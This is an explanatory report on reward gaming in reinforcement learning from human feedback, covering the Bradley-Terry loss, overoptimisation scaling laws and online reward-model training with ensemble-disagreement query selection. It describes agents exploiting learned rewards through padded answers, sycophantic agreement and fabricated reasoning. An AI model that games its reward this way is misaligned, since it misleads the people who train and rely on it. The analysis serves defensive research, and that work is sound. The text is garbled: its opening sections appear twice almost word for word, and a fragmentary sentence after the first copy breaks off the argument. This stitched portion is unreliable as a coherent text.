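# Online reward-model training and uncertainty-based query selection as defences against reward gaming

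## Learned reward models and how agents exploit them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. This works when somebody can write the reward down, as with the score of a video game, but nobody has a formula for scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer. For such tasks, researchers ask people to judge samples of the agent's behaviour, train a neural network to predict the judgements, and use the network's output as the reward. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become a standard stage in training language models.

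A recurrent failure of learned reward models is that the agent finds behaviour that the model scores highly but people dislike. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled reward learning up to modern neural networks, and their algorithm included two measures relevant to this failure. People kept judging the agent's current behaviour throughout training, so that new judgements could correct the reward model. The algorithm also selected the samples on which several reward models disagreed most for people to judge.

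### From comparisons to a reward

An agent's policy is the rule that chooses an action, such as a joystick movement, given an observation, such as the last few frames of an Atari game. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions produced by running the policy, and a clip is a short stretch of a trajectory, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments. The reward model is the network fitted to human judgements. It scores each step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. For a language model, the prompt serves as the observation and the whole answer as the action, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model then gives the whole answer a single score.

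People can't reward every action, because an agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rest. Each query showed a labeller two clips side by side, and the labeller picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The simulated robot tasks needed about 700 queries and the Atari games 5,500, or between half an hour and five hours of human time per task.

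The researchers asked labellers for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. On the robot tasks, comparisons gave better results than even exact scores supplied by a program, because the size of the rewards varied so much that the network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, neither format was consistently better. Labellers need a moment to grasp what is going on in a clip, so showing them a single frame wastes most of their effort. As a compromise, the researchers used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

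To turn choices into numbers, the method borrows a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, close kin to the Elo ratings of chess. If the reward model's scores for two clips sum to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Take sums of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, and the formula gives about 0.88. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

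$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the labeller chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and a half each for a tie. In the worked case a vote for the first clip adds 0.13 to the loss and a vote for the second adds 2.13, so a surprising label pulls much harder on the network than an expected one.

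That pull is a problem when the label is wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The 0.88 becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 0.84, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. A wrong label then adds at most about 3 to the loss, whereas under the plain formula the loss grows without limit as the gap between the clips' predicted rewards widens.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so scores of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. A reward model therefore contains no information about whether behaviour is acceptable in any absolute sense. Its score for behaviour unlike anything in the labelled pairs is an extrapolation.

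### What can be wrong with the reward

Reward gaming is behaviour that scores highly on the reward model but poorly by the standard the model is meant to represent. Papers also call it reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the machinery that computes the reward, for instance by altering the code or the stored value. Gaming exploits a mistake in that machinery without altering it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning among the forms of reward gaming in language models.

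Leike and colleagues call gaming "in principle solvable by improving the reward model", but they say that solving it in practice may be the greatest weakness of the approach. Collecting more labels is the obvious way to improve a reward model, though how much it helps depends on what caused the model's mistakes.

One source of reward-model error is missing data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Suppose the longer answer is always the better one in the training comparisons. The fitted model may then reward length itself, even far beyond the point where extra words improve the answer. The labels are all correct, but the comparisons include no bloated answers. More labels can fix this error if they cover the behaviour in question.

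The labels may also be wrong, because labellers misclick, tire, or misread a confusing clip. In most games in the 2017 Atari experiments, agents trained on human feedback did about as well as agents trained on error-free feedback, or slightly worse. Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but biases that labellers share remain. If labellers as a group overrate confident prose, collecting more of their labels trains the reward model to reproduce that bias more precisely.

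Some things are also hidden from the labeller. The standard scoring of the simulated robot tasks includes a penalty for large torques, which strain the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tasks because torque does not show in a video clip, so the reward model could not have learned it from people watching the clips. Leike and colleagues name harder cases, such as machine code, or a gene whose release into an ecosystem has effects years later. In these cases the labeller needs to see more or have help in judging, because further labels from people who see the same things add nothing.

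More labels therefore help most with errors caused by missing data, but training keeps creating new errors of this kind. This happens because of distribution shift, where a model fitted to one range of inputs is used on a different range. For example, an agent that is new to a game rarely survives the opening, so early clips mostly show the opening. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no early clip contained, and the reward model's scores for these are guesses.

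Optimisation also steers the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound on ordinary samples, but it gives its top score to the rare answer, which is the worst of the three. If labellers see random pairs, only about 4% of the pairs include that answer. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ (and rescales), where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose the rare answer scores 0.1 higher than the next best and $\lambda$ is 0.02. Its odds against that answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and its share of all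 answers rises from 2% to at least 75%.

### Measuring the gap

Measuring reward gaming requires comparing the learned score with the true standard. Using human judgments as the standard is expensive because the effects are small and plotting a curve takes many measurements, so researchers use two substitutes. In games and simulated robotics, where a true reward exists, a synthetic oracle answers each query by choosing the clip that earned more of it. The agent never receives the true reward, but the experimenters can plot it. Language tasks have no such score, so a large "gold" reward model stands in for human preference. It labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy while the experimenters track both scores.

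Both substitutes have the same limitation. Gao and colleagues note that their design captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. An experiment without human participants cannot reveal exploits that work by fooling people.

With that restriction, theirs is the classic measurement. A gold model of 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 90,000 served for training, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies were frozen reward models: nobody updated them while a policy trained on them. As a gauge of how far optimisation had gone, the study used the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, a measure in nats of how much the distribution of answers has changed. Proxy scores kept climbing. Gold scores climbed, levelled off and fell. With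 $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula returns to zero, with the whole gain lost, at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

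Best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays fixed and the proxy picks its favourite among $n$ answers, gave a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers chose that form on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, which makes it more than a fit after the fact. One prompt in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by the proxy's score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado: the proxy score had gone from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score down to −0.34. (By 30,000 the pick was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, so the pattern is clean only when averaged over many prompts.)

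Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies barely beat chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons clearly improved the proxies, while making four passes over the same comparisons had no effect. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual guard against gaming, acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though the researchers warned that this result may depend on their settings.

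The fall in the curve is evidence about which kind of error causes it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of a point of gold score, which is half a point when the variances are equal. This fraction can be small but never negative, so such noise can slow the rise in gold score but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failure on answers outside its training data. This is an inference, and some non-normal noise could also produce a decline, but it fits distribution shift well.

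Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language-model judges. In one run, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo-style rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating by a gold judge of 32 billion parameters fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared, and this is a single run whose gold rating fluctuated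 near the end. Across runs, the drop in gold rating from peak to end averaged 130 points with judges that reasoned first and 60 with judges that did not.

More telling, to my mind a stranger's first guess would have picked the wrong judges.

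## Learned reward models and how agents exploit them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that brought more reward. This works when someone can specify the reward, as with the score of a video game, but nobody has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled or how helpful an answer is. For such tasks, researchers ask people to judge samples of the agent's behaviour, fit a neural network to the judgements, and use the network's output as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a standard stage in training language models.

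Agents trained on learned reward models often find behaviour that the model scores highly but people dislike. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled reward learning from human judgements up to modern neural networks, and its algorithm included two measures that bear on this failure. People kept judging the agent's current behaviour throughout training, so new judgements could correct the reward model. The algorithm also selected for judgement the samples on which several reward models disagreed most.

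### From comparisons to a reward

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, such as a joystick movement, based on an observation, such as the last few frames of an Atari game. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions. A clip is a short stretch of a trajectory, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments. The reward model is a network fitted to human judgements. It scores each step, and a clip's score is the sum of its step scores. For a language model, the prompt is the observation and the whole answer is the action, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model gives the answer a single score.

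People can't reward every action, because an agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game and no one can watch all of it. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest. Each query showed a labeller two clips, and the labeller picked the better one, called them equal, or declared them impossible to compare. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The simulated robots used 700 queries and the Atari games 5,500, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

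Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them because they found that people compare much more consistently than they score. On the robot tasks, a network fitted to comparisons also did much better than one fitted to exact scores from a program, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither format was consistently better. Labellers need a moment to understand what is happening in a clip, so very short clips waste most of their effort. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip.

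To turn choices into numbers, the method borrows a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, close kin to the Elo ratings of chess. If the reward model's scores for two clips sum to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Take sums of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, and the formula gives about 0.88. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

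$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the labeller chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and a half each for a tie. In the worked case a vote for the first clip adds 0.13 to the loss and a vote for the second adds 2.13, so a surprising label pulls much harder on the network than an expected one.

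That pull is a problem when the labeller makes a mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The 0.88 becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 0.84, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. One careless answer on an obvious pair then adds at most about 3 to the loss, whereas under the plain formula the loss grows without limit as the gap between the clips' predicted rewards widens.

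The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so scores of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. A reward model therefore contains no information about whether behaviour is acceptable in absolute terms, and its score for behaviour unlike anything in the labelled pairs is an extrapolation.

### What can be wrong with the reward

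Reward gaming is behaviour that scores highly on the reward model but poorly by the standard the model is meant to represent. Papers also call it reward hacking or overoptimisation. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) distinguish gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward itself, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the machinery that computes the reward, for instance by altering the code or the stored value. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning among the forms gaming takes in language models.

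Leike and colleagues call gaming "in principle solvable by improving the reward model", but they say that uncertainty about whether this can work in practice is possibly the approach's greatest weakness. Collecting more labels is the obvious way to improve a reward model, and how much it helps depends on what caused the error.

Missing data is one source of error in a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If the longer answer is always the better one in the training comparisons, the fitted model may reward length itself, even far beyond the point where extra words improve the answer. The labels are all correct, but the comparisons include no bloated answers. More labels can repair this error if they cover the behaviour in question.

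The labels may also be wrong. Labellers misclick, tire, or misread a confusing clip. On most of the Atari games in the 2017 experiments, human feedback did about as well as the same number of error-free labels, or slightly worse. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not a bias that labellers share. If they tend to overrate confident prose, more labels will make the reward model reproduce that bias more precisely.

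Labellers also cannot see everything that matters. The standard scoring of the simulated robot tasks penalises large torques, which strain the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tasks because torque is not directly visible in a video clip. Leike and colleagues name harder cases, such as machine code, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects come late. More labels from people with the same view do not help in such cases, because the labeller needs a better view or help in judging.

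More labels help most with reward-model errors caused by missing data. Training keeps producing these errors through distribution shift, which occurs when a model is fitted to one range of inputs and then used on another. For example, an agent that has just started learning a game rarely survives the opening, so early clips mostly show the opening. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no early clip contained, and the reward model's scores for these are unreliable.

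Optimisation also steers the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a small example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks accurate on ordinary samples, but it gives its top score to the rare answer, which is the worst of the three. If labellers see random pairs, only about 4% of the pairs include that answer, so the error matters little at that stage. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ (and rescales), where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If, for example, the rare answer scores 0.1 above the next-highest answer and $\lambda$ is 0.02, its odds against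 that answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and its share of all answers goes from 2% to at least 75%.

### Measuring the gap

To measure reward gaming, experimenters must compare the learned score with the true standard. Using human judgement as that standard is expensive because the effects are small and plotting a curve takes many measurements, so researchers use two substitutes. In games and simulated robotics, where a true reward exists, a synthetic oracle answers each query by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The agent never receives this reward, but the experimenters can plot it. Language tasks have no such reward, so a large "gold" reward model stands in for human preference. It labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy model learns from the labels, and the policy trains on the proxy while the experimenters track both scores.

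Neither substitute can reveal exploits that work by fooling people, because the experiments involve no people. Gao and colleagues note that their design captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

With that restriction, theirs is the classic measurement. A gold model of 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 90,000 served for training, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They were frozen reward models: nobody updated them while a policy trained on them. As a gauge of how far optimisation had gone, the researchers used the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, a measure in nats of how much the distribution of answers has changed. Proxy scores kept climbing. Gold scores climbed, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of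 the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula returns to zero, with the whole gain lost, at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays fixed and the proxy's top score decides among $n$ answers, gave a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers chose that form on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000, where it held, which makes it more than a fit after the fact. One prompt in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The winner among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The winner among 100 was a sentence about a tornado: the proxy score had gone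 from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score down to −0.34. (At 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, so the pattern is clean only on average over many prompts.)

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many different comparisons gave a clear improvement, whereas making four passes over the same ones had no effect. A penalty on KL divergence, a common guard against gaming, acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warned that this result may depend on their settings.

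The fall in the curve is evidence about what kind of error causes it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of gold score, or half a point if the variances are equal. This fraction can be small but never negative, so such noise can slow the rise in gold score but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failure on answers outside its training data. That explanation is an inference, and non-normal noise could also produce a fall, but it fits the mechanism of distribution shift well.

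Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of fixed language-model judges. In one run, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo-style rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating by a 32-billion-parameter gold judge fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared, and this is a single run whose gold rating fluctuated near the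 end. Policies trained on judges that answered without reasoning lost an average of 60 points between a run's peak and its end, compared with 130 for those trained on reasoning judges.

Choosing judges by ordinary test accuracy would have favoured the wrong ones. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judges at every size, yet in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained on them reached a lower peak gold rating. An intermediate version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, was also better for training than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on old data doesn't measure how well a judge will rate the answers a policy produces next, which is presumably why *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) checks its proxies against a gold model on the policy's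 own outputs every 50 steps. The gold judge is itself only a model of Reddit votes, which it matched 79% of the time. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more labelling would help. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and raised the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score attainable, with optimisation halted at the peak, grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% while $M$ rises 500-fold. The trend held when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, more often on close pairs than on clear ones, which supports the view that random labelling errors average out. The experiment selected and reweighted answers from a fixed pool and trained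 no policy. More importantly, every comparison came from the starting policy, and the theory behind the law assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the rewards. Collecting labels on a policy as it changes breaks that assumption, and the paper leaves adaptive collection to future work.

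## Training the reward model alongside the agent

Christiano and colleagues countered distribution shift by repeatedly refitting the reward model to comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour. This is online reward-model training. Many papers on language models use "online" for any method in which the policy writes new answers during training, even if a frozen reward model scores them all. For reward gaming, the important distinction is whether the reward model receives new labels during training.

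### The loop and its settings

The 2017 algorithm runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent plays and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards. The second takes pairs of clips from that play and sends people the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. The third trains the reward models on people's answers and passes the new parameters to the agent. No process waits for another, so the policy keeps optimising the old reward while people are still labelling earlier clips.

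The Atari reward model trained quickly, so the bottleneck was the supply of labels. On the researchers' hardware, the model processed about one label per ten steps of play, or 3,000 labels in 30,000 steps of a 50-million-step run.

Each Atari run began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, which presses buttons more or less at random. The reward model was trained on these for 200 passes before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained policy.

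After that the labelling rate fell. At step $T$ it was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000},$$

so it had halved by step 5 million and was down to one eleventh at step 50 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a decent reward model from the start but also some labels left over for the new situations that a better agent reaches. The schedule has a cost for gaming, since labels are scarcest when the policy is best at finding errors. Real contractors followed it only loosely. They worked at uneven rates, and the researchers suspected that this concentrated the labels in narrow parts of some games.

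The Atari reward model trained on only the last 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough weight once the total had grown large. If an exploit appears late and draws 50 labels, those make up 1.7% of the last 3,000 but 0.9% of a full record of 5,500.

The reward model may forget what it learned from discarded labels. By the end of a 5,500-label run, the oldest 2,500 labels had dropped out of the buffer. If labelling kept to the schedule, these came from roughly the first 8 million steps. Suppose some of them had trained the reward model to give an early exploit a low score. The policy has since abandoned the exploit, so no new clips show it and no new labels replace the old ones. The score doesn't rise at once, but nothing in the training data now keeps it low. If it drifts up far enough, the policy can relearn the exploit. The 2017 experiments did not vary the buffer size, so how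 often this happens is unknown.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) instead kept every label and trained in rounds. In each round, the policy trains for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward model, an annotator labels randomly chosen pairs of clips from those steps, and the reward model then trains on all the labels so far. A full run has 500 rounds. The policy first learns from human demonstrations of the game, so the 500 initial comparisons show a policy that already imitates a person.

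### Why the loop should expose exploits

Ibarz and colleagues justify the loop by arguing that annotators can label exploitative behaviours "as soon as they feature significantly in the agent's policy". This argument has five premises.

1. Optimisation makes an exploited error frequent in the policy's behaviour.
2. Frequent behaviour gets into the clips that labellers see.
3. Labellers recognise the behaviour as bad.
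4. The reward model generalises from their labels to other instances of the behaviour.
5. The policy can unlearn the behaviour once it no longer pays.

If all five hold, an exploit that pays well enough to spread will also be corrected, and nobody has to foresee it.

The claim that exploits become frequent is well supported for exploits that work almost everywhere. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes language models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing, in which patterns favoured by the reward model spread to most responses and even to the models' reasoning, which the reward model did not score. But an exploit can also depend on a rare situation. A policy that misbehaves on only one prompt in ten thousand may earn the highest available reward on that prompt, yet the misbehaviour will almost never appear. Some actions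 also do their damage the first time, before they can become frequent.

Sampled clips can miss even frequent behaviour if it doesn't fit into a single clip. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happens in the clip and to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so a clip that begins just after the agent has died counts as average play. This rule is sensible for short-range mistakes because it stops labellers from guessing. But a manoeuvre that looks harmless for two seconds and loses the game a minute later gets no bad labels under this rule, however often the agent performs it.

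Recognition fails when labellers like what they see, and further rounds then strengthen the exploit.

I would trust the premise of generalisation least if it weren't for the experiments on games. A label records only which of two clips was preferred, without identifying the feature that made the other one bad. A network can therefore fit the label by penalising something narrower than that feature, such as the exploit in one room of a game or in one form of words. *Evolving Penalties* is directly relevant to this problem.

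When researchers retrained the reward model on the exploitative behaviours they had discovered, gaming continued. The new reward model scored 78.61% on the test set against the original's 78.48%, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. Explicit penalties did help. The researchers' method discovers and updates these penalties during training and adds them to the learned reward. They don't depend on the reward model generalising, but they too can target a behaviour only once it appears in the policy's outputs. The result comes from a single-task set-up and may not carry over to games.

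To unlearn an exploit, the policy must keep trying alternatives, because a corrected reward can't reinforce actions that never occur. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms because these cope well with a changing reward, and tuned a bonus for varied actions on the robot tasks for the same reason. The agent in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments kept taking about 1% of its actions at random. It also learned from stored experience, recomputing the reward with the current reward model each time it reused an experience, so corrections applied to past play as well.

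Even if every premise holds, the argument covers only one exploit at a time. Closing one loophole may lead the policy to exploit another, and the premises don't limit the number of loopholes.

### The comparison with adversarial training

Ibarz and colleagues liken the loop to adversarial training, a way of making image classifiers more robust. A program searches for small changes to a picture that make the classifier err, and the classifier then trains on the changed picture with its correct label. In the reward-learning loop, the policy performs this search by pursuing reward, and the annotator supplies the correct label.

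The analogy with adversarial training explains why optimisation pressure can be useful, because it finds the errors that most need labels. But it also makes online reward-model training look easier than it is. A slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the correct label is already known, and a program can generate thousands of such pictures. A policy needs many thousands of steps to find an exploit, and a person must then judge it. The policy is also the system the researchers want to use, and it gets worse at its task for as long as the reward model rewards the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent gaming only with frozen reward models, but under online training they also saw game scores drop temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

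### How soon an exploit reaches a labeller

The schedule in Ibarz and colleagues' paper allows a rough estimate of the delay, though the probabilities below are this report's own calculations. A full run used 6,800 labelled pairs of clips, 500 of them at the start. The other 6,300 were spread over 500 iterations, an average of 12.6 pairs, or about 25 clips, per iteration. Each iteration contained 4,000 clips' worth of play, so annotators saw about 0.6% of it.

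If a fraction $q$ of all clips show a behaviour, and the program draws $n$ clips independently, the chance that at least one of them shows it is $1-(1-q)^n$. Because the labelling rate fell, $n$ was much larger early on than later.

| Stage of training | Clips per iteration | Behaviour in 1% of clips | Behaviour in 10% of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | about 105 | 65% | over 99% |
| Average | about 25 | 22% | 93% |
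| End | about 10 | 10% | 65% |

An exploit that makes up a tenth of the agent's play is therefore likely to be seen within an iteration or two, even late in training, but one that is just emerging can go unseen for about ten iterations.

These figures apply to the synthetic oracle, which supplied labels after every iteration. Human annotators labelled clips about every six hours, or every 12 iterations. Between those rounds, the agent took 1.2 million steps, about 22 hours of play at 15 steps a second, with no new human labels to correct its reward.

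An exploit can also be sampled without being corrected. A fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37%, was held out to check for overfitting, so a single label on a new exploit had a better than one in three chance of never entering the training data. Only a comparison between the exploit and something else can show that the exploit is worse. If a fraction $q$ of the clips show the exploit, a random pair provides such a comparison with probability $2q(1-q)$. This is 18% when the exploit appears in a tenth of the clips and 50% when it appears in half. It falls back to 18% at nine tenths, because most pairs then show the exploit twice and the labeller can only choose the better instance of it.

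The 10% allowance for random answers slows the correction further, because it weakens the pull of surprising labels. The pull on the difference between the two clips' scores becomes

$$\frac{0.9\,p\,(1-p)}{0.9\,p+0.05},$$

where $p$ is the plain formula's probability for the choice the labeller made. If the exploit leads by 2 points, the pull is 0.60, compared with 0.88 without the allowance. If it leads by 5, the pull is 0.11, compared with 0.99. A reward model that is very sure of its mistake treats the first vote against it as a probable slip, and it may take several such votes to move it.

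### What theory supports

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the general case for updating an objective. In their model, a human values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. They prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level. The proof requires that extreme states be impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

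A simplified version of their recommender-system example, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. Utility is ad revenue plus community well-being, and the sum of their squares can be at most 68. Revenue starts at 2 and well-being at 8, for a utility of 10. As the robot maximises revenue, utility first rises to 11.7, when revenue and well-being are both 5.8. It then falls to 8.2, when revenue is 8.2 and well-being is 0, which leaves the human worse off than at the start.

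Updating helps because the human can change the proxy at the turning point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the proxy always contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, then gains in the proxy are real gains, as long as the state stays close to where it was at the last update. The guarantee requires that the robot wastes no resources, moves slowly relative to the time between updates, and doesn't obstruct the human. Without the first condition, the human can guarantee no better than zero gain, by switching the robot off at once. A 12-iteration wait for labels makes the speed condition harder to meet. Their analysis also assumes that the human knows exactly which attributes matter most, whereas a reward model has to estimate this from comparisons.

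Research on data coverage deals with the estimation. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, bound the loss from optimising a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le O\big(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

Here $J$ is true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the trained one. $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy within the allowed KL distance raises the probability of an answer. In the earlier example of three answers, training raised the probability of the worst one from 2% to at least 75%, so $C$ is at least 37 and a small average error can become a large loss. The "online" in the paper's title refers to fresh answers scored by a frozen reward model. The analysis involves no new preference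 labels, which Song and colleagues leave to future work.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, take up that case. They study a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and in each round the labels concern the latest policy's answers. With a large enough batch, each round brings the policy closer to the target, so its answers cover the target better and the next batch is more informative. To come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, a learner restricted to the starting policy's answers needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $C$ again measures coverage. With fresh labels the requirement is about

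$$\max\!\big(R^2/\varepsilon^2,\; C\ln(R/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $R$ bounds the distance from start to target. For $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a million comparisons against about 46,000, leaving out constants that may be large.

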